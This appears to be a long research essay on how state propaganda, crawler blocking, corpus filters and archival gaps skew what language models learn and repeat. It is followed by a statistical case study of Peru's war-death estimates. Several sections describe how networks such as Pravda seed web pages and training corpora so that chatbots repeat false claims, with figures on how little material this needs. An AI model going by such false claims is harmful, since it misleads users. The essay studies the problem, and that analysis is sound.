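The two audits differ much more in how often models repeated false claims than in how often they linked to the network. The wording of the questions could explain most of the difference in repetition. If NewsGuard's 150 neutral questions had also produced false answers 5 per cent of the time, the leading and malign ones would have needed a rate of just under half to bring the overall figure to a third. That is plausible, since the models tested on HistoricalMisinfo mostly abandoned the factual account when asked for the revisionist one. But the actual rate for NewsGuard's neutral questions could have been much higher, so the calculation shows only that the two results are compatible.

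Scoring probably contributed too. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as doubtful. If Alyukov and colleagues had counted their own 20 "conflicting" and "unverified" answers as repetition, their rate would have doubled to about 10 per cent. It might have risen further, since answers that did not cite the network could also have been hedged.

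Both audits included the same neutrally worded question: "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?" Four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated the story as fact and cited the network. In the later audit, six of 32 answers cited the network, all of them from Grok, and across all 13 questions at most four answers used such links to support a claim. Wording and scoring don't explain that difference very well. The choice of chatbots might, and so might the date, because by April chatbots could find NewsGuard's own widely reported debunking. In November 2025, in an informal retest for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Alena Radina found that ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected this story and another from NewsGuard's list.

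### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", a term from research on search engines for subjects on which there is little or no reliable material. On their account, a chatbot cites the network when a search finds little else. The chatbots cited the network in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims, 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and 20 of the 160 answers about obscure details.

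In the frequency-matching formula, only pages about the particular question count, so the Pravda network's millions of other articles make no difference. If the network has 1,000 pages on a famous battle and other writers have 99,000, its share is 1 per cent, but if it has five pages about a laboratory that nobody else has mentioned, its share is 100 per cent. A search tool narrows the comparison further, because the chatbot reads only the few pages that the search returns.

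Invented events are especially likely to lack independent coverage, because newspapers have no reason to report that a president hasn't bought Hitler's old retreat until someone claims he has. A real event can also lack it if only one side wrote about the event. In both cases a few pages can dominate the coverage, so an organisation's share of the coverage of one question may matter more than its total output.

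The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. The researchers judged which questions were poorly covered without counting the reliable pages on each. Of their ten narrower questions, five from NewsGuard and five obscure ones of their own, half produced no citations of the network. Citations also varied greatly by chatbot. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 and Grok the other six, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network. On three questions Copilot cited it in all eight of its answers. NewsGuard also describes the Azov story as widely debunked, which makes it less likely that Grok cited the network because nothing better existed.

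Data voids and grooming are also not obviously rival explanations, because a network that copies everything will fill some voids without aiming at them. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas someone trying to exploit voids would presumably concentrate on obscure subjects. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but a user who asks about one of the affected subjects gets the same answer whether or not the void was filled deliberately.

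### Later tests of chatbots with search

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, used broader questions. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek three questions on each of five subjects: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. They asked every question in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and collected 300 answers.

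About 18 per cent of the answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state, a category that includes RT and Russian ministries. The rate was 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for "malicious" ones that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. But only two links in the test led to the Pravda network. This is consistent with the second audit, where questions on well-covered subjects never led to the network.

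The 18 per cent figure measures citation, not agreement, so it should be compared with the 12 and 8 per cent in the table rather than the 34 and 5. Some of these citations may be proper, since a chatbot can quote a ministry to explain Russia's position. Others were harder to recognise as Russian. For example, ChatGPT cited an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website when it answered the same request in Italian, Spanish and German.

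The language of the question made little difference, as state-attributed sources appeared in 9 to 12 of the 60 answers in each language. In the Chinese and Israeli cases, by contrast, language had a large effect. One possible reason is that the sources for the Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English. The test also left out Russian and Ukrainian, where differences seem most likely.

InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five language models in July 2026 on claims by another Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned organisation created by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Of the 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 per cent refuted them. Demos warns of people placing false material on respectable-looking websites for chatbots to find.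 This would take far fewer pages than the Pravda network publishes.

### Live search and training

A page can affect a chatbot's live searches from when a search engine lists it until the chatbot's developer blocks it. But text a model learned in training continues to affect its answers until someone retrains the model.

In most of these audits, the chatbots searched the web as they answered. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test cited an article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit was published, which was almost certainly too recent to be in the chatbot's training data. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search. Gemini produced about 14 of the study's 21 false confirmations without ever citing the network, so those answers could have come from training, other pages or guesswork.

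*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines the network's presence in training data. The lab found 37 of the network's articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. The sites help crawlers by publishing a directory of their pages. DFRLab concludes that this material "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects of interest to Russia, but that goes beyond its evidence. Each monthly crawl has about two billion pages, and the 40,000 articles cover many subjects. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to instil a single false claim, even in much more concentrated training. The network's articles could plausibly matter for claims that hardly anyone else has written about.

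A text's presence in Common Crawl also doesn't guarantee that a model learns it. The lab gave the openings of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that hadn't been further trained for conversation. The model completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same method didn't reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The lab could not properly test Pravda articles because most appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

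The network's claims can also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages, about half of them in Russian and 30 per cent in Ukrainian. A developer who blocks the network's sites could still train on a Wikipedia sentence that relies on one of them. Some developers do block the sites; *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's domains from a multilingual model's training data. The original posts from state media and Telegram may still remain, just as scripted Chinese articles remain on unrelated websites. Removing duplicates would also reduce the effect of the network's many copies, though it might miss machine translations.

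Tests without search can show what a model has learned, but not where it learned it. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open models on ten Russian narratives, including the claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people" and denials of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. All four models shared a base, Google's Gemma 3, but developers had adapted three for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. When asked in Russian, a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the narratives least, while the Russian-oriented one rejected them most strongly. A model's answers can therefore lean the opposite way from what its intended audience would suggest, so it is risky to infer any particular source's influence from the answers alone.

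To show that the Pravda network had changed a model's weights, researchers would first need evidence that the model had trained on the network's pages. A model could complete a TASS report because it had learned it from TASS, so reproducing the network's translation errors would be better evidence. American Sunlight Project found one such error, "BRIKS" for BRICS, across the network's sites. The researchers would then turn off search and ask the model about the network's claims in many wordings.

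Even a false answer would not identify the cause. To do that, a developer would have to train a pair of models, an approach Waight and colleagues called ideal, removing the network's pages from one model's corpus but keeping the original Russian posts in both. Any consistent difference between the two models' answers would then come from the network's copying and translation. An easier test would compare models trained before and after the network's pages reached Common Crawl in large numbers, using claims the network had spread and similar ones it had not. Newer models differ in many other ways, but a change confined to the claims the network had spread would be hard to explain otherwise.

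## Whose records reach a training corpus

The Pravda network can publish thousands of articles a day about a war that is still going on. For older conflicts, the balance of text depends more on who kept records at the time, whose papers survived and who later put them online. Archivists and historians have argued about such questions for decades. Their main concept is archival silence, a gap that exists because nobody wrote something down, because someone destroyed the record, or because nobody can consult it. (The Society of American Archivists uses a broader definition that also covers distorted documents.)

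A training corpus resembles an archive in some ways, since a small group of people decides which of other people's documents go into it. Few of those deciding are archivists, and most of the documents come from the open web, so records that exist only on paper have little chance of getting in.

### Who can afford to keep records

The American historian Howard Zinn argued in *Secrecy, Archives, and the Public Interest* (1977) that wealth and power largely determine which records exist, survive and become available. He first made the argument in 1970 to a meeting of archivists, many of whom took offence when he called their neutrality "a fake". He said this can happen even when archivists are unbiased. Governments, companies and armed forces have the most money to find and preserve documents, and they can also decide who sees them. Archives prefer written documents, which favours people who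 can write. They also spend more on preserving existing records than on making new ones, so people who left no papers remain unrecorded.

Zinn offered a few examples as evidence. A federal commission was backing publication of the papers of 33 Americans, one of whom was Black. When he asked Columbia University's oral history collection to record the civil rights movement in the South as it happened, the staff declined, citing money and priorities, though the collection had projects on the Air Force, the Navy and the Marines. He presented his general points as a guess from "small experience", and so few examples can't show how large the bias is. But the mechanism is plausible, because storage and staff cost money everywhere.

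Schwartz and Cook (2002), in *Archives, Records, and Power*, put more weight on archivists' own decisions. Archivists keep a tiny fraction of the records people create, and how they describe that fraction affects what later readers find. Schwartz and Cook also cite research which found that people altered First World War records afterwards to make generals seem less to blame for the slaughter on the Western Front. A well-funded side can therefore leave an archive that is both large and misleading.

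They add that archivists are not conspiring with the powerful, that record-keeping is often chaotic, and that groups resisting a government sometimes keep their own records. Still, the theory explains why the document counts in the frequency-matching formula could differ greatly even if both sides suffered equally and told the truth equally often.

### Silence at four moments

In *Silencing the Past*, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) distinguished four moments when gaps arise: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives, and the making of history "in the final instance", when people decide what was significant. A massacre can disappear at any of them. Perhaps no witness writes about it, an office throws the report away, historians leave the report out of their books, or the public ignores the books.

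The distinction matters because the remedies differ, as Trouillot's three main cases illustrate. The first is a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. Enough evidence survived to tell his story, but historians had not put it together. The second is the revolution itself. Trouillot argues that people at the time found it unthinkable, so even the original sources treat it as insignificant. The third is Columbus's first voyage, which has abundant sources and narratives, but apparent agreement about its importance hid a long history of conflict over what it meant.

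If Trouillot is right about the revolution, adding documents from the period to a corpus would not correct a model's account of it and could make the account worse, because the model would see more text by people who dismissed the event. For the colonel, a single well-researched modern article might help more than the scattered sources it draws on, because models recall facts best when a passage names the subject and the answer together.

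Trouillot also rejects the idea that history is simply the winners' story, because that wouldn't explain why winners tell different stories. Part of his explanation is that events leave physical traces, such as buildings and mass graves, which limit what anyone can plausibly claim. This limit is weaker for a language model trained on text, because a grave affects the model only if someone excavates it, writes down what it contains and publishes the result.

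### From 1,000 incidents to 16 records

Small disadvantages can add up to a very large one because a document has to get through several stages before a model can learn from it. Someone has to write it, it has to survive, someone has to digitise it and publish it openly, and the corpus builders' filter has to keep it. (These stages overlap with Trouillot's moments but do not match them one for one.)

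Suppose sides A and B each suffer 1,000 incidents, and each incident leaves at most one record. At every stage, the share of B's remaining records that gets through is half the share of A's.

| Stage | A's rate | A's records left | B's rate | B's records left | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone writes a record | 0.8 | 800 | 0.4 | 400 | 2 to 1 |
| The record survives | 0.8 | 640 | 0.4 | 160 | 4 to 1 |
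| Someone digitises and openly publishes it | 0.5 | 320 | 0.25 | 40 | 8 to 1 |
| The filter keeps it | 0.8 | 256 | 0.4 | 16 | 16 to 1 |

If $r_{A,k}$ and $r_{B,k}$ are the two sides' rates at stage $k$, the final ratio is

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B}=\prod_{k=1}^{4}\frac{r_{A,k}}{r_{B,k}}=2^4=16.$$

No single stage looks very unfair, yet frequency matching would give A's account 94 per cent of the probability on a question where the two accounts conflict. Making any one stage equal would only reduce the ratio to eight to one. A developer could instead balance the totals by training the model on each of B's documents 16 times, but those documents would still cover only 16 of B's incidents, and the model would learn nothing about the other 984.

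The arithmetic assumes that all of B's incidents have the same chance of passing each stage, which is unlikely. Suppose that half of them happen in a town with the same rates as A, and half in villages where the rate is zero at every stage. Averaged over all B's incidents, the rate at each stage is still half of A's, but 128 records reach the corpus instead of 16. A's lead shrinks to two to one, but none of B's records come from the villages. So a fairly even count of documents does not guarantee that both sides' experiences are in the corpus.

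The example also includes only one record per incident. If each of A's records appeared four times and each of B's appeared once, the final ratio would be 64 to one. The average state-media article appears roughly four times in the English part of FineWeb.

### When governments destroy records

South Africa's apartheid government deliberately interfered with the second stage. Verne Harris joined the State Archives Service in 1985, hoping to pass information to the resistance, and later helped investigate the destruction of records for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. He writes in *Seeing (in) Blindness* that the state confiscated or destroyed its opponents' records. He says it also destroyed its own, especially between 1990 and 1994, while it was negotiating the transition to democracy and wanted to keep information from the next government.

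Over six to eight months in 1993, the headquarters of the National Intelligence Service destroyed an estimated 44 tons of paper and microfilm. Some opponents of apartheid also destroyed their own papers out of fear. The Pretoria branch of the Black Sash did so in 1988 after one of its members was detained.

Harris was a committed opponent of apartheid, so he is not a neutral witness. He acknowledges this, and that the resistance had its own secrets and blind spots. But the investigation was official, and its findings do not depend on his word alone.

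Harris, in *The archival sliver*, calls what remains a sliver because documents cover only a small part of what people remember, and archives hold only a small part of the documents. He concedes that the role of power is easiest to see in extreme conditions such as South Africa's, but other countries offer similar cases. In their introduction to *Archival Silences*, a collection of studies from around the world, Moss and Thomas report that British officials in Malawi burned many sensitive local records and shipped others to Britain at independence. The later government of Hastings Banda destroyed records to hide its own wrongdoing. Records are also lost by accident, as when a fire in 1919 destroyed most of Malawi's government records from the previous three decades.

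The two kinds of destruction in South Africa affect the balance of text differently. Burning an opponent's papers leaves fewer documents on the opponent's side, as in the worked example. A government that burns its own files has fewer documents of its own, but it still benefits, because an intelligence officer's report on a political killing may be the best evidence for the victim's family. The formula must therefore count documents by the side they support rather than by who wrote them.

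### Records that incriminate their owners

Large bureaucracies write a great deal down, including things that later embarrass them. This is the main weakness in the argument that the powerful control the past through their archives. In Brazil, the files of the political police have become relevant to compensation claims by victims of the dictatorship. Moss and Thomas suggest that the loss of such files in several states may help explain why 9,000 claims were still pending 41 years after the country's amnesty.

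Schwartz and Cook argue more generally that historians can read the records of the privileged "against the grain", looking for evidence the writers did not mean to give. Jamaica's colonial records are a difficult case because nearly everything in them concerns plantation business, and enslaved people appear as assets. A historian can still use a list of assets to establish that particular people existed and that someone owned them.

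Language models probably learn less from such records during pretraining than historians do. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the ledger's words, so it most directly learns to write about people as the ledger does. A capable model might reach the historian's conclusion if a user gave it the ledger and asked the right question. For ordinary questions, though, an incriminating archive probably helps most after someone has published an account of what it proves.

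### Archives that shout

In a 2024 essay for the American Historical Association, the historian Karin Wulf, of the John Carter Brown Library, argues that some collections "shout". They are so large, and institutions have spent so much on cataloguing and publishing them, that they draw attention away from everything around them.

Her main example is the papers of President John Adams and his family at the Massachusetts Historical Society. The society holds millions of other items, but this collection of over 100,000 has an expert edition, digital access and its own search system. Half a century earlier, Zinn had guessed that more money was going into Adams's papers than into recording soldiers' experiences in Vietnam. One result of the investment, which Zinn might have welcomed, is that researchers now search the digitised papers of Adams and other early American leaders for information about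 the people these men and their contemporaries enslaved.

Abundant records also distort history by overshadowing less prominent ones. The less prominent records still exist, but people are less likely to find them, and so less likely to quote them or write about them. Wulf's own library holds works by the English writer Mary Wollstonecraft and the Mexican poet Sor Juana Inés de la Cruz, but cataloguers never put either in the category "women authors".

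Digitisation is the most important part of this for a corpus. Moss and Thomas relate a contributor's worry that digitisation programmes concentrate on an archive's treasures, which would make already famous collections even more prominent. Poorer institutions are further behind. Malawi's National Archives have not catalogued any consignment of records from 1964 to 1990 because they lack staff. Those papers have survived, unlike many others, but a web crawler can't collect them.

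### News sites that turn crawlers away

Recent news is usually digital from the start, so the obstacle is access. Many newspapers charge readers, and many also try to keep AI companies' crawlers out, usually with robots.txt, a file listing the crawlers that a site's owner doesn't allow. Compliance is voluntary, though large AI companies' crawlers generally comply.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares 3,369 news sites that a media-rating organisation considers reliable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reliable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the reliable sites barred crawlers such as Common Crawl's. Old copies of the files show that 23 per cent of reliable sites completely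 barred at least one AI crawler in September 2023.

The pattern also appears in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), a broader survey of the million most visited websites. Overall, 34.2 per cent of news outlets barred OpenAI's crawler, as did 55 per cent of those with high standards of factual reporting. Politically neutral outlets were the most restrictive, at 58 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent of right-leaning outlets.

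Sites with a lot of text are also more likely to have restrictive rules. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to three corpora had such rules, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. The paper also notes that some of these rules come from the hosting platform's settings and are not written by the site owner.

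None of these figures measures the effect of paywalls. A crawler without a subscription presumably gets only what a publisher gives away, which would again favour state outlets, since most of them are free. The richer party does not automatically supply more text in this case, because a newspaper that depends on subscriptions has a reason to withhold its reporting, while a ministry wants as many readers as possible.

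*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examined the effect of removing every site that has opted out of crawling from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. As of January 2025, the removal hardly changed the mix of text, and models trained on the reduced corpus performed almost as well. This is good evidence that blocking has not yet transformed training data as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the coverage of particular events. If two local newspapers and a ministry are the only sources on a village killing and both newspapers block crawlers, the corpus keeps only the ministry's account, and the loss would not show up in any measure of the overall mix.

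Publishers have also become stricter since then. Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers by default and admit only approved ones (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*), so some developers may still get this reporting while the builders of open corpora do not. Blocks leave older copies in place, which helps explain why American publishers have told Common Crawl to delete its archive as well as stop collecting (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

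The dispute has spread to internet archives. Euronews' *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026) covers publishers' efforts to stop AI companies from getting their articles through these archives. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) argues that blocking the Internet Archive, which has preserved newspapers online since the 1990s, is like forbidding libraries to keep copies of a newspaper. The objection has some force, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the Internet Archive's old copies to measure the rise in blocking, and future historians of today's wars will need the same kind of evidence.

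### Filters as archivists

The last stage is filtering, which takes place in the corpus builders' own software. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes corpora as informal archives and compares filtering to appraisal, in which archivists judge which documents are worth keeping. Corpus builders mostly treat filtering as a technical problem, but they are also judging whose writing is worth keeping.

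Desai and colleagues give the example of C4, the corpus in which Dobrovolsky counted pages about Crimea. Its creators removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad words". A later investigation found that this filter missed a lot of harmful language and disproportionately removed pages that mentioned sexual minorities or were written in African American English. Desai and colleagues also cite evidence that common quality filters select against writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas.

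None of these studies tested the filters on texts about war, but the risk is fairly clear. A survivor's account of rape or torture may well contain a word on such a list, while the army's press release about the same operation will not. In many civil wars the victims are also poor and rural and have little schooling. Where this is true, the filter would work against the people who were already least likely to leave a written record.

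The comparison with archives has limits. Archivists choose documents for future readers, whereas corpus builders choose them mainly to improve a model's performance. A web page usually stays online after a filter drops it, but a document may be destroyed if an archive turns it down. Occasionally a corpus accidentally preserves the only copy of a page that its owner has since deleted.

The larger difference between archives and training corpora is how much people know about their contents. Archivists record a document's provenance (who made it, and in what context) and traditionally keep papers from one source together in their original order. They also write finding aids, which are guides to what a collection contains. Most corpora have little or no information about provenance and nothing comparable to a finding aid. A historian who opens a ministry's file knows that a ministry wrote it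 and can read it with suspicion. A model may be trained on the same paragraph from a machine manufacturer's website, with no sign of where it came from. The experiments with invented newspapers suggest that models can learn which sources to favour, but only if the text contains something that identifies the source.

Some corpus builders have made their text easier to inspect. ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages, has a public search tool, and the open corpus Dolma has a similar one. With such tools, an outsider could check how many documents support each account of a massacre, but would need statistical methods like those used for Peru's war dead to estimate how many killings left no document at all.

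## Peru's count of its war dead

From 1980 to 2000 the Peruvian state fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group. Before Peru set up a truth commission in 2001, human rights groups and the ombudsman's office had documented around 9,000 deaths and attributed more than 90 per cent of them to the state, according to *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties* (Rendon, 2012). The commission's interviews raised the total to 24,692. More of these deaths were still attributed to the state (11,564) than to the Shining Path (9,243), so anyone who simply counted records would have concluded that the state killed the most people.

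The commission instead attributed the largest share of deaths to the Shining Path. In *How many Peruvians have died?*, written for the commission's final report, Ball, Asher and colleagues (2003) estimated that 69,280 people had died or disappeared (95 per cent confidence interval 61,007 to 77,552). They attributed 46 per cent of these deaths to the Shining Path and 30 per cent to the state. If these estimates are right, nearly two thirds of the dead were on no list, and the Shining Path had killed about half of those unlisted people.

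This dispute is useful here because statisticians have argued in unusual detail about how to correct for gaps in the records and whether the correction worked. It does not involve language models.

### Estimating deaths that are on no list

Capture-recapture estimation began as a way to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, tags and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of the population. With lists of the dead, a name that appears on two lists is like a tagged fish caught again.

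Suppose two lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ names and share $m$ of them. The first list then includes a fraction $m/n_2$ of the people on the second. If it includes the same fraction of all $N$ victims, then $m/n_2=n_1/N$, and so

$$N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Here is an invented example with two parties to a war.

| | Victims of party X | Victims of party Y |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the first list | 100 | 60 |
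| Names on the second list | 80 | 10 |
| Names on both | 40 | 2 |
| People recorded | 140 | 68 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 300 |
| Estimated total with one more shared name | 195 | 200 |

Party X has twice as many recorded victims as party Y, but Y has more estimated victims. The first list is missing eight of Y's ten victims on the second list, which suggests that it missed most of Y's other victims. However, Y's estimate depends on only two names that appear on both lists. It would fall from 300 to 200 if a clerk realised that two spellings belong to one person and found a third match, and rise to 600 if one of the two matches turned out to be a mistake.

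*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for using the formula. Matching must be correct, and nobody can enter or leave the population between lists, which is automatically true when everyone in it is dead. The lists must also be independent, and everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. These last two conditions are harder to meet in a war.

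Lists are not independent if, for example, one organisation refers families to another. To measure this, take the odds that a person on the first list is also on the second, and divide them by the odds for a person who is not on the first. If the result is $\theta$, the total becomes

$$N=n_1+n_2-m+\theta\,\frac{(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{m}.$$

Independence means that $\theta=1$, which gives the original formula. But if $\theta$ is 2 for X's lists and 0.5 for Y's, X again has more victims than Y, 260 to 184. Two lists aren't enough to calculate $\theta$, because the calculation requires the number of people on neither list.

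Unequal chances of being recorded cause a similar error. Suppose that 100 people died in a town and 100 in remote villages, and that two independent lists each include 80 of the town's dead and 10 of the villagers. The lists will share about 64 names from the town and one from the villages. The formula gives 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125 deaths instead of 200. Applying it to the town and the villages separately gives 100 for each, which is correct. Statisticians call this stratification, and it works only if they can tell which groups had different chances of being recorded.

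A third list helps with dependence. Researchers can count how many people on it are on both of the other lists, on one, or on neither, and use those counts to calculate $\theta$ for that group. They still have to assume that $\theta$ is the same for everyone else. Adding more lists allows weaker assumptions, but some assumption is always needed. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that models that fit the recorded names equally well can give arbitrarily different totals.

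### How the commission reached its estimate

Ball and colleagues used three lists: the commission's, drawn from 16,886 testimonies; the ombudsman's; and one they made by merging several smaller lists, mostly from human rights groups. Two teams matched the names separately and agreed on 94 per cent of their decisions.

The lists were far from independent. Among victims of the state who appear on the commission's list, the published counts imply a $\theta$ of about 13 between the other two lists. Some of this dependence probably comes from combining regions with very different levels of documentation, so the team divided the country into nearly 60 areas to reduce the problem.

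The Shining Path's victims were harder to count because about 95 per cent of those on record appeared only on the commission's list, compared with about a third of the state's victims. Ball and colleagues attribute the difference to the organisations' purposes. Human rights groups concentrated on the state because it had signed agreements to respect human rights, and nearly all the relatives who came to them were reporting abuses by state agents. The commission had a mandate to investigate every killing, whoever was responsible.

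The lists overlapped too little to estimate the Shining Path's victims directly. Applied to the national totals, the three-list method described above gives about 143,000 unrecorded victims of the Shining Path. That figure depends heavily on the only two people who appear on both of the other lists but not on the commission's. If there were three, the estimate would fall to about 95,000.

For each area, Ball and colleagues therefore estimated the state's victims alone and the combined victims of the state and the Shining Path, then subtracted the first number from the second to estimate the Shining Path's victims. This gave national totals of 31,331 for the Shining Path and 20,458 for the state. But in Ayacucho, the department with the most deaths, the two estimates did not differ statistically significantly, and in Lima and neighbouring Callao the state had killed significantly more people.

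Two choices probably lowered the state's figure. The team put deaths with an unknown perpetrator in a separate category with those caused by smaller armed groups, although the state or the Shining Path must have been responsible for most of them. This lowered the Shining Path's figure too. The team also left out records without a precise enough location. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), a later analysis of the same data, counts about 2,600 such records, 73 per cent of which concern victims of the state.

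### Rendon's objection

Silvio Rendon, an economist, argued that subtraction exaggerates the Shining Path's total. In his 2012 paper, he imagined a biologist who catches and recaptures many raccoons, and catches many possums but never recaptures one. The biologist then estimates the number of possums by subtracting the number of raccoons from the combined population.

Suppose two rounds of trapping catch 100 raccoons each, with 50 caught both times, so the estimate is 200 raccoons. The first round also catches 100 possums and the second catches none. For the two species together, the formula gives 200 × 100 / 50, or 400 animals, and subtracting the raccoons leaves 200 possums. But there is no evidence from the traps of more than 100 possums. The extra 100 come from assuming that the first round caught possums at the same rate as raccoons, one in two.

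The commission's estimate relied on much the same assumption. Its list included 2,365 of the 7,676 state victims on the other two lists, or about 31 per cent. If the 8,955 Shining Path victims on its list were also 31 per cent of the total, the Shining Path killed about 29,000 people, close to the 31,331 that Ball and colleagues estimated area by area.

Rendon argues that the rates may have differed. A family that had already reported a death to two organisations without getting justice might not bother to tell a third, while a family that nobody had asked before might be eager to talk. The commission would then have reached a larger share of the Shining Path's victims than of the state's, and subtraction would overstate the Shining Path's total.

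In 2012 Rendon estimated that about 28,000 people had died, 60 per cent of them killed by the state. In *Capturing correctly* (Rendon, 2019) he raised the total to about 48,000, still attributed the larger share to the state, and concluded that the commission had increased the distortion. With his newer method, he estimated killings by the Shining Path directly only in the nine of 59 areas where the lists overlapped enough, and extrapolated from those to the rest of the country. He also treated unknown perpetrators as missing information instead of as a separate group, a change his critics accept.

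### The reply and a new list

Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had both worked on the 2003 estimate, replied within two months. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which had advised the commission, summarises their case in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*. Manrique-Vallier and Ball argued that Rendon's nine areas were unrepresentative, that his method performed worse than the commission's in statistical tests, and that his estimate was lower than the number of victims already on record.

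The objection about the nine areas seems right. Lists tend to overlap most where they include a large share of the dead, so places with enough overlap for a direct estimate will usually have fewer unrecorded deaths than places without it. Extrapolating from the places with enough overlap would make the national total too low.

The argument about recorded victims relied on a new list, which a Peruvian ministry compiled from its own survey between 2001 and 2006. The Shining Path had killed 12,442 of the 20,468 people on it. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) combines this list with the older data and assigns likely perpetrators to the records that lack one, which gives 19,636 recorded victims of the Shining Path. Rendon estimated a lower total, 18,341, for recorded and unrecorded victims together.

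An estimate of all victims can't be lower than the number already recorded, so 18,341 is too low unless many of the recorded victims are duplicates, which HRDAG considers unlikely. The upper end of Rendon's confidence interval (15,637 to 21,045) is still arithmetically possible, but it would mean that the lists already included at least 93 per cent of the Shining Path's victims, which is hard to believe for a war fought in remote mountains and forests.

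HRDAG also applies the two-list formula to the new data and gets 32,691 victims of the Shining Path, close to the commission's figure. HRDAG warns against relying on this number because the lists were not independent and some victims were more likely than others to be recorded.

The ministry's list also provides a rough check on the assumption behind the subtraction. Of the 12,442 Shining Path victims on the list, 4,090 (33 per cent) were already in the 2003 data, close to the 31 per cent rate for the state's victims. Nearly all of the 2003 data on Shining Path victims came from the commission. The comparison has the same weaknesses as the two-list formula, but it gives no sign that the commission had reached the Shining Path's victims at a much higher rate than the state's.

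### Seven lists instead of three

Rendon published a rejoinder, and three of the four people behind the commission's 2003 estimate published a full reanalysis, *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019). They used the six original lists separately and added the ministry's list, which they rebuilt from published PDF files because the ministry had lost its digital archive.

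The combined lists name 34,962 people, more than Rendon's 2012 estimate of all deaths. They record 17,687 victims of the Shining Path and 12,901 of the state, reversing the order of the earlier raw counts. This supports the commission's claim that many of the Shining Path's killings had gone unrecorded. But the new order also depends on who collected the names. The ministry's survey could have had its own gaps, so the new raw count is no more a fair sample than the old one.

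In their reanalysis, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues assumed that victims fall into hidden groups with different chances of appearing on each list, and used the overlaps between lists to work out the groups. They also estimated who killed the people whose records name no perpetrator. They ran the model with two sets of starting assumptions. Under the "conservative" set, which they prefer, victims are somewhat more likely than not to appear on a list. The "diffuse" set mostly leaves this open.

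Both versions estimate that the Shining Path killed more people than the state did. The conservative version attributes 33,736 victims to the Shining Path and 22,331 to the state, with a probability of practically 100 per cent that the Shining Path killed more. The diffuse version attributes 34,267 to the Shining Path and 29,391 to the state, and the probability falls to about 90 per cent. Most of the difference between the versions is in the state's total, so the starting assumptions matter even with nearly 35,000 names.

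In the researchers' own analysis, which side killed more people depended on whether the model took account of region. When they first divided the victims by perpetrator but not by region, they estimated that the state had killed 33,840 people, more than their figure of roughly 30,000 for the Shining Path. Dividing the country into 12 regions cut the state's estimate to 17,621 and hardly changed the Shining Path's. They had good reasons to divide it, since both the war and the recording of deaths varied greatly from place to place. When they later split some regions further, one of them redrew the boundaries without seeing the results, to avoid choosing a convenient answer.

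Other statisticians have since attributed more deaths to the state than to the Shining Path again. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* uses the 2003 data without the ministry's list and assumes that two lists are independent among victims who are alike in age, sex, location and other recorded details. Its total of 68,874 is almost the same as the commission's, but it includes 20,756 victims of the state, 13,313 of the Shining Path and 25,749 of unidentified perpetrators.

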